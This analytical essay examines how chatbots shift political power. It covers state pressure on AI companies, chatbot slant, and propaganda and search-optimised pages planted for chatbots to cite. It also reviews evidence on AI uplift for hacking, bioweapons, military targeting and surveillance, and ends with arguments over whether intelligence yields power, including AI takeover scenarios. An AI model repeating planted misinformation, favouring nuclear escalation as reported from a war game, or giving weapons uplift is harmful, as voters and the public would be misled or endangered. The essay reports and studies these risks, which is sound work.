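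Governments may also be able to pressure a chatbot's owner. The New Republic argues that the Trump administration has built the means to control what chatbots tell voters. It cites the administration's attacks on AI companies as "woke", its break with Anthropic, and the cheap federal deal it gave xAI a couple of months after the Hitler episode. These examples show that officials can reward and punish the companies, but they are weaker evidence that officials control the answers, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military use and surveillance. Still, a company that depends on government contracts has a reason to avoid answers that annoy the government, even if nobody asks it to.

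### Slant that nobody planned

Chatbots can favour one side without anyone intending it. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection regulator tested chatbots as voting aids. University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. Several other parties hardly appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. One of these, D66, still narrowly won the election, though it might have won by more with fairer chatbots.

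Visibility in chatbots may also be a result of political success. RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) suggests that visibility in AI search results may have contributed to the success of Nigel Farage's party in Britain's May 2026 elections. An analytics firm had given chatbots 5,000 prompts and found that they mentioned Farage far more than any other leader. But he was leading a rising party that journalists wrote about constantly, so the chatbots may simply have reflected his prominence.

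Governments can affect chatbots' answers through the text that models learn from. A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Tech Policy Press interprets this as a return on investment in state-run media. To influence answers this way, a government needs the money and legal authority to run newspapers and keep critical ones from publishing, but it doesn't need to own a chatbot.

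The owner's home country does not reliably predict a chatbot's slant. The peer-reviewed audit *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that the Chinese model DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chatbot's slant is deliberate, or even measure it well. During the 2024 American campaign, a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. A moderate slant is much harder to prove in a chatbot than on a newspaper's front page,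 because each user sees a different answer.

### Writing for chatbots

People who don't own a chatbot can publish web pages for chatbots to find. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and adding passages from the results to the text the model reads. An industry called generative engine optimisation helps clients get their pages chosen. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025.

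This can take little time and money. Caixin Global (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features. He used software to generate just over ten fake articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly. Few established sites could have contradicted him, because nobody else had written about the wristband.

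Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, got a similar result with a real subject. He used teams of AI agents to collect information on thousands of American candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief, and hoped that both chatbots and people would use it. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, written for *The Washington Post*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) asked chatbots from six companies for a guide to the November 2026 election at an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. By Ezrick's count, Microsoft's systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

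The percentages come from a single request for a full voter guide, so they don't apply to every question about the election. That request suited the Ballot Brief unusually well, because few sites try to cover every race. Ballotpedia, an established one with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. Many news organisations block AI companies on purpose, for copyright reasons. A small site can therefore become a major source partly because better sites block chatbots.

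In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and society, objects to Ezrick's politics and notes that he was chief marketing officer at Rumble, a video service popular with the right. That job is a reason to check the site for bias, but the mistakes Duncan and Schaul found look more like carelessness. The site merged two candidates called Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited a senator with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that mistake.

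Such errors can matter even when nobody planned them. When Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 of the guides, 48% didn't name the congressional district for the address and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so only about 41% were right. In one case ChatGPT had copied the wrong district from a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

Ezrick's success conflicts with a strict version of the capital view. He had no broadcaster or large staff, but he reached people who had never heard of him. AI agents replaced much of the staff he would otherwise have needed, and chatbots brought him the audience. His success doesn't fit the persuasion view well either, because he didn't have to convince readers of anything. His pages only had to match the question and look useful to software, and readers trusted the answers because of the chatbot's reputation.

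### Propaganda as a source

Operators with more money can use the same method. The Cipher Brief describes leaked Russian plans for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, meant to influence which sources search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of material that may already have had this effect.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, founded this fake human rights group in 2021, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. Researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles, including one that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, and asked the models about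 them in English, French and German. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the group's story, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The answers contained 437 different links to the group's material, spread across sites that referred to one another. This makes one source look like many, a kind of astroturfing aimed at software. Miller, who led the study, also argues that the operation built its pages for AI systems, partly because 98% of the pages the team checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, answers that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and that it also appears on Demos's own page about the report. That makes the setting poor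 evidence of intent. The post also says the researchers never tested whether the models had found the claims online or remembered them from training. The links suggest that at least some answers drew on live pages, but they don't show that anybody designed those pages to attract chatbots.

Another problem is that the models the team tested may differ from the chatbots people use. OpenAI said its model had been retired and had only ever been available to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, instead tested six chatbots that ordinary people use, with questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. An older audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), also used the public versions, and checked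 a NewsGuard report about Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites.

| Test | Answers | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Not given here | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Kremlin claims, some very obscure | 5% supported the claims |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | 15 recent false stories | About a quarter failed to debunk the story clearly |
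| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | 50 claims by one propaganda group | 16.6% served the group's aims |

The tests used different questions and standards, so the table doesn't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. The wording of the questions alone makes a large difference to the results. In a 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which The Insider summarises, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and 24% of answers to manipulative ones.

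Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when a question closely matched a story that reliable outlets had not covered. They blame data voids, subjects on which good information is scarce, more than successful manipulation of chatbots. If data voids are the cause, publishing a good fact-check may prevent more false answers than hunting for Russian websites. But a propagandist can also create a void by inventing a story that journalists have not yet had time to investigate.

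People who don't ask a chatbot usually look elsewhere, and the alternative may be worse. NPR found that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, and that the AI summaries above those results did so most often. A propagandist may therefore gain when people read the summary at the top of a search page instead of asking a chatbot.

### The Talarico video

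On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former student falsely accused James Talarico of sexual abuse. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. The sources AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation.

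NewsGuard had asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. A chatbot could truthfully say yes, because the video did accuse him, but that answer would mislead almost everyone unless it added that the video was fake. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real man whose name the video used had said he wasn't the person in it. The void lasted about a day, but many people first saw the video during that time.

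Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that chatbots gave the story the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than any meme could. The first claim is plausible, but for the second she gives no figure for how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico, and most who did had probably already heard the rumour. The chatbots are therefore more likely to have confirmed the story than to have spread it. That is still harmful, because these people were trying to check whether it was true. Brandt adds that it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or reached them by luck.

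### How long the influence lasts

None of these tests measured what users believed after reading an answer or how they voted. People may not open a cited page, and a chatbot may cite a page only to reject its claims. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those answers used the links to support false claims.

An outsider's influence also lasts only as long as the chatbot's owner allows. After Duncan and Schaul told OpenAI about their results, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4% in their second round of tests. Ezrick could do little about that. The capital view explains this part well, because a company with a large user base can cut off a small publisher by changing which pages its chatbot cites.

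Companies don't always notice the problem or act quickly, though. In the same second round, Claude, which had previously relied on established non-profit guides, began linking frequently to the Ballot Brief. In 2024, X's chatbot repeated false election information for more than a week before the company corrected it, according to the Brennan Center. Better defences seem possible. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for planted misinformation, found that existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but that a simple defence greatly reduced the attacks' success without making answers much less useful.

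Users can also compare chatbots, which limits what any one owner can do. Someone who distrusts Grok can put the same question to Claude in a few seconds. Comparing protects people better against an owner who slants answers than against a planted source, because rival chatbots may rely on the same page. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all cited the Ballot Brief at some point, and Google's and Microsoft's products both repeated the accusation against Talarico. Voters can avoid the problem by checking their ballot with their election office, but Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Schaul and Duncan that this is "not where consumers are going".

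## What harm can a chatbot do without persuading anyone?

The debate over the persuasion view and the capital view is mostly about what voters believe, which posts they see and who pays for the adverts. Some harms don't depend on influencing anyone. A hacker can shut down a hospital whose staff know nothing about him, and a virus infects people whatever they think. In hacking, weapons research, military work and surveillance, a language model supplies only part of what the user needs.

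### Power to destroy and power to rule

Noah Smith's Noahpinion post on regulating AI like a weapon describes two fears. One is that if a single company controlled a superintelligent AI, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". The other is an angry teenager with a lethal virus. Only the executive would have the power to rule, which means getting large numbers of people to do particular things day after day, such as paying taxes and obeying courts. The teenager might kill more people than most wars do and still be unable to govern the survivors.

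Threats can sometimes turn the power to destroy into power over other people. For a threat to work, the victims have to believe that the person making it can carry it out, and that he won't if they give in. Hackers who demand ransoms can meet both conditions, because they can show that they have locked a company's files and can hand over the key once it pays. Both conditions are harder to meet for someone with a contagious virus. Proving that he has it would help the police find him, and releasing it would also infect people who had done what he asked.

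This limits what the capital view can explain. Ruling is expensive, so wealth is a reasonable guide to who might manage it, but destruction can be much cheaper. Smith compares AI agents to the airliners that terrorists flew into buildings on 11 September 2001, because few people had realised beforehand how destructive an airliner could be. The official commission on those attacks estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, which is less than the average cost of showing an AI-made campaign advert in 2026.

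Smith thinks somebody will almost certainly use an AI agent for an attack, because people eventually use every technology to destroy things. That may be right, but how bad the attack would be depends on what the attacker lacks and whether a model can supply it.

### Hacking

To break into a computer system through a flaw in its software, someone has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner didn't allow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier ones at both tasks. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software first. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in only one of the two skills.

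Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had argued it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were partly right, because some of the tests they relied on had used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave to outside organisations was clearly better.

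The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Counts of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were searching much more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data over the internet, had already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws. The new model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check them.

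Government tests support the finding on exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Quinn, who covered the tests for the technology site Digit, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had put a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies also broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

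Criminals can do a lot of damage without the strongest model. Epoch AI cites the start-up AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The developer of an open model can't cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal.

AI could increase crime by making old methods cheaper, without making any single attack more sophisticated. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000, so an attempt brings in $5 on average. If each attempt takes a person an hour, the crime isn't worth the time. If software can make an attempt for 50 cents, the crime becomes profitable, and so do attacks on small firms and clinics that criminals used to ignore.

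More recorded flaws can mean more danger even if attackers exploit the same share of them. Suppose they exploit 1% of the flaws recorded each year, and AI tools double the yearly total from 50,000 to 100,000. The number of exploited flaws then doubles from 500 to 1,000. Neither the share nor the number measures damage, since one flaw in a program that everybody uses can do more damage than a thousand in obscure ones.

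Defenders can use the same models. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that Epoch AI cites, estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing for it in under three weeks. A company like that has people to fix the flaws, but a small hospital may receive a growing list of urgent software fixes and have nobody to install them. Hacking doesn't fit the capital view neatly, because criminals with little money can gain at the same time as rich defenders. After breaking in, though, criminals still have to find something the victim will pay for, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught.

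### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers measure this risk as uplift, the help a chatbot gives beyond what people could get without it. A chatbot that gives someone a dangerous fact provides no uplift if an ordinary search turns up the same fact. A good trial therefore compares people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet.

Even partial help from a model could matter, because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose there are five, and an untrained person has a one-in-five chance of completing each. His chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If a model raises his chance to four in five on two planning steps, his overall chance rises sixteenfold, to about 1 in 200. But if he can't get into a laboratory, his chance is still zero.

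Several trials have looked for uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a desk. A team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had people with a little scientific training write attack plans for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two older studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

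| Study | Participants | Work | Models | Result, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | Summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 100 people | Written answers about biological threats | GPT-4 | At most a mild improvement, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer tasks | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
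| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Planning attacks of four kinds | A pre-release model, in a paper from July 2026 | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people or teams to the two conditions, as did RAND. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with a technical background, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups by prior use of language models.

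The desk study and the laboratory study used models of about the same age but got very different results. In the desk study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

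Hong and colleagues gave 153 people a laboratory, materials, and up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use models without safety filters. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with models and five without. Specialists had predicted a success rate of 27%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%.

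With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The results are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Other measures in the same trial favour the models. About 69% of people with a model succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the main result showed no clear benefit, so it deserves less weight, but modest uplift seems more likely than none.

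Part of the problem was that the models often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because people learn to handle equipment more easily by watching somebody do it. Between the second week and the eighth, model users became less confident in the help they were getting, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

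The Amazon study shows that impressive answers don't necessarily provide uplift. Experts judged that the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. Yet neither kind of plan improved enough on those of people with only a search engine to meet Gupta and colleagues' strict standard. The improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one, so smaller benefits could have gone uncounted. The radiological plans did meet the standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and there was no uplift above the threshold when the test was repeated. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

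The newest models are more than a year ahead of those in the laboratory trial, and their developers treat them as more dangerous. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that, as a precaution, it treats the model as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges that the model can't yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

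The ratings behind this judgement varied a lot. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic's testers found that the model sometimes presented guesses as figures and made errors of scale. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these mistakes, but others carried them forward, much as the novices in the laboratory trial did.

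The company's next release, in November, was more capable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets a version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for the other version. These decisions rest largely on the developer's own tests. In an outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and arrange independent assessments.

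Some developers' trials are too small or poorly suited to the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared ten novices using the company's new model with ten using an existing one, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither model offers material uplift. But no group worked with web search alone, so the result would be the same whether the two models helped equally or didn't help at all.

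Trained people may gain more from a chatbot than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They also already have some things a model can't supply, such as practical skill and access to a laboratory. The best-known cases of suspected misuse involve trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. Leong's headline makes a stronger claim than Anthropic's own wording. The same research on a pathogen can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a company that sees only the questions may not be able to tell which the user intends.

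These cases fit the capital view better than the teenager with a virus does, because state-backed groups have money and staff. But the capital needed here is a laboratory and a few trained people, which many universities have. A model could therefore increase the number of dangerous groups long before it helps someone working alone.

### Military work

An army can use a language model for much of its office work, such as summarising reports and translating documents, and for some work closer to the fighting. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* story carried by the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, reports that, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The story also mentions that Claude was used in the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás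 Maduro, but does not explain how.

The evidence on targeting is less direct. American officials told the newspaper that a human would remain part of every decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still affect which targets a commander considers and how quickly he acts. In a war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly favoured launching nuclear warheads. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, said that such advice could influence a human's decision to fire. The story doesn't show that officers would follow it, but requiring a human decision offers less protection if that person has two minutes to decide and sees only one recommendation.

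An army gains more from this than an individual does, because it already has data for the model to process and the means to act on the results. Suppose an intelligence agency collects 100,000 messages a day and has enough analysts to read 5,000. A model could read the other 95,000, which the agency had been collecting but could not use. A private citizen with the same model has no intercepted messages to give it. Even if he learned where an enemy commander was, he would have no aircraft to send and no legal authority to send one.

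The secure computers matter too. According to the *Post*, Amazon began working with American intelligence agencies in 2013 and spent years building computing systems that could hold secret material. It later invested billions in Anthropic, which helped Claude reach the military's classified networks before its rivals did. Palantir, a software company that had long worked for the military, also offered Claude on its own systems. Much of what made the model useful to the Pentagon therefore existed before the model did, and a small armed group couldn't buy it.

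Cheap technology can still help the weaker side in a war. One reader of the Noahpinion post pointed out that remote-controlled aircraft, once a hobby, now destroy oil refineries and radar stations. A militia would benefit from using a language model to translate captured documents or write software for such aircraft. But an army could use the same model for these tasks and many others, so the model might not narrow the gap in power between them.

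Armies' use of language models is much easier to establish than how much they benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives no figures for plans that improved or mistakes that Claude introduced. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to defend and officials wanted fewer limits on their use of the model, so both had reasons to describe it as important. Amodei argued that current systems weren't reliable enough to control weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians. Reading more material also produces more leads, including false ones, and somebody has to check them before an aircraft takes off.

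### Surveillance

Long before chatbots existed, governments and companies could collect far more information about people than they could read. Phones record where their owners go, and people write down much of what they think in messages and posts. Most people were protected because reading it all would have taken an enormous number of staff.

Having a chatbot read text now costs far less than paying a person to read it. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so reading a million words costs about $11. Paying a person $30 an hour to read the same text at 250 words a minute would cost about $2,000.

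Suppose a government has the messages of ten million people who each write 5,000 words a day:

| Reader | Cost per person per year | Cost for ten million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | About $3,650 | About $36.5 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About $19 | About $195 million |

The second row leaves out the cost of collecting the messages and of generating the model's written conclusions. Anthropic's rules might also forbid the work, but an agency could run an open-weight model itself, and a smaller one would probably cost less. Many governments that could not spend $36.5 billion a year on reading messages could spend $195 million.

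Models can also work out facts that people never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by several hundred Reddit users and asked the models to infer details such as where each person lived and how much they earned. Somebody might mention a local tram in one comment and a school term date in another, which together reveal a city. The best results were about 85% accurate on the first guess, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The team checked the models' answers against those of human readers, so the study shows that models can do cheaply what a patient person could already do, which matters where the patience required was what stopped people from doing it.

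A model that reads everything can still flag mostly harmless people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning a violent crime, and a model correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among ten million people, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 plotters and about 100,000 others. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous, and police would still have to investigate the whole list. These mistakes would matter much less to a government that mainly wanted to frighten its critics, because people who fear being flagged may stay quiet whether or not the list is accurate.

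Who gains therefore depends mostly on who has the data. Telephone companies know whom people call, platforms hold private messages, and chatbot companies hold conversations in which people describe their health and marriages. Governments can demand some of this data by law and buy more. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US director of national intelligence found that American agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data about people, much of it sensitive.

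This is why the phrase "all lawful purposes", which the Pentagon wanted in Anthropic's contract, left room for disagreement about surveillance. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Amodei was concerned that existing surveillance laws don't account for what AI can do. Both could be sincere, because if an agency may legally buy more records than its staff could ever read, a model lets it learn more from them without any change in the law.

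An individual can benefit too, but mainly from what people have made public. A stalker could use a model to work out where somebody lives from years of posts, and a blackmailer could use one to search for the author of an anonymous account. Neither can read the target's private messages without breaking into an account. Their victims may suffer badly, but a stalker can't watch a whole country the way an agency with the right data can.

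### What each kind of harm still requires

The last column of this table rates the evidence for what models add, rather than how severe the harm could be.

| Kind of harm | Who gains most | What remains scarce | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Probably criminals with little money, and defenders with large staffs | People to repair systems; for criminals, ways to collect money safely | Strong on what models can do, weak on how much crime and damage they add |
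| Biological and chemical weapons | Probably trained people with laboratories, more than novices | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Strong for desk work in biology; limited for laboratory work, where the main trial used mid-2025 models; weaker for chemistry |
| Military work | States with intelligence services and modern forces | Secret data, secure computers, weapons and legal authority | Strong that armies use models, weak on how much the models help |
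| Surveillance | Governments and companies that hold private data | Access to the data, investigators and legal authority to act | Strong on the lower cost of reading, weak on how widely governments use it |

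## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A language model doesn't come with a laboratory, secret data or legal authority. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often answer that a clever enough system would get those things for itself. Their answer assumes that intelligence brings power. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in May 2026 that people assume this too easily.

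### Patel's argument

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation in which somebody asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's argument from there has four steps:

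1. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it is the same thing as power by definition, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
2. If intelligence is skill at abstract and technical reasoning, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Physicists don't run the world, and extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.
3. Power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him authority.
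4. Developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, a kind of skill that is not strongly correlated with power.

Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

Capital plays no part in the argument until that prediction. Trump's authority comes from an election and a constitution, and the army would ignore a billionaire who tried to give it orders. Someone could accept all four steps and still reject the capital view.

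Patel moves too quickly from achieving goals to having power. A gardener who grows good tomatoes achieves a goal without anyone trying to stop her. The definition also ignores what people start with. When Trump lost the presidency in January 2021 and regained it in January 2025, his power changed far more than his mind could have. Chess players begin with equal pieces, so the result mostly reflects their skill. One could similarly define intelligence as how much someone achieves with given resources. Stalin would then not automatically rank as the most intelligent, and whether intelligence brings power would be an empirical question.

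### Other people get in the way

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related argument about economic growth in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI would soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shop owners don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand all this, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

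These cities already have the technical knowledge, but intelligence could still help them overcome the other obstacles. Many cities built water systems despite opposition, partly because somebody worked out whom to compensate and which streets to dig up first. A machine could help with such planning, although someone with money and authority would still have to carry out the plan.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus writes about war and politics using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction", meaning the obstacles that plans meet in practice. Elkus complains that in many stories about an AI takeover, only the humans meet friction. The machine manipulates people smoothly, although real people misunderstand instructions, pursue their own interests and cheat. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, colluded to make the software that managed them raise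 prices.

Elkus's main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a small circle, and informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what the person above wanted to hear. The example also counts against Patel's argument, because Putin had plenty of authority but still acted on bad information, since he couldn't make people tell him the truth. An adviser that could compare thousands of reports and spot the flattery might have helped him a lot, if he had been willing to listen. Elkus says his objections don't decisively refute the takeover stories. Friction makes every plan slower and less reliable, but it doesn't set a limit on what a better planner could achieve.

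### How clever are powerful people?

Swedish military records allow a partial test of Patel's claim that the most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. For decades Sweden tested almost all young men for military service at about age 18, and researchers can link their scores to their later careers.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores of 59,000 men with their wages around the age of 40. Scores and wages were strongly linked overall, but the link disappeared above about €60,000 a year. Above that wage, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 to 3% (Linköping University, 2023).

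In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, which has very similar records, and didn't find it. Average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. In a note he calls very preliminary, Terviö says the difference remains a mystery. The two countries may separate wages from business profits differently, or some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test. The plateau may therefore be peculiar to Sweden. But even in Finland, the average score of the top 1% of earners was only at about the 80th percentile, so many men had higher scores and lower pay.

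Chief executives are a better test than high earners, because high pay isn't the same as power. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. It used their results on the written test and on an interview in which military psychologists rated each man's maturity, energy, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of the men on the written test and 92% on the interview, was taller than 74% and earned more than 99.9%.

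These results contradict Patel's remark about height, at least in business. When Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, the interview counted for 58%, the written test for 31% and height for 12%. Together, the three traits still left most of the selection unexplained. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive.

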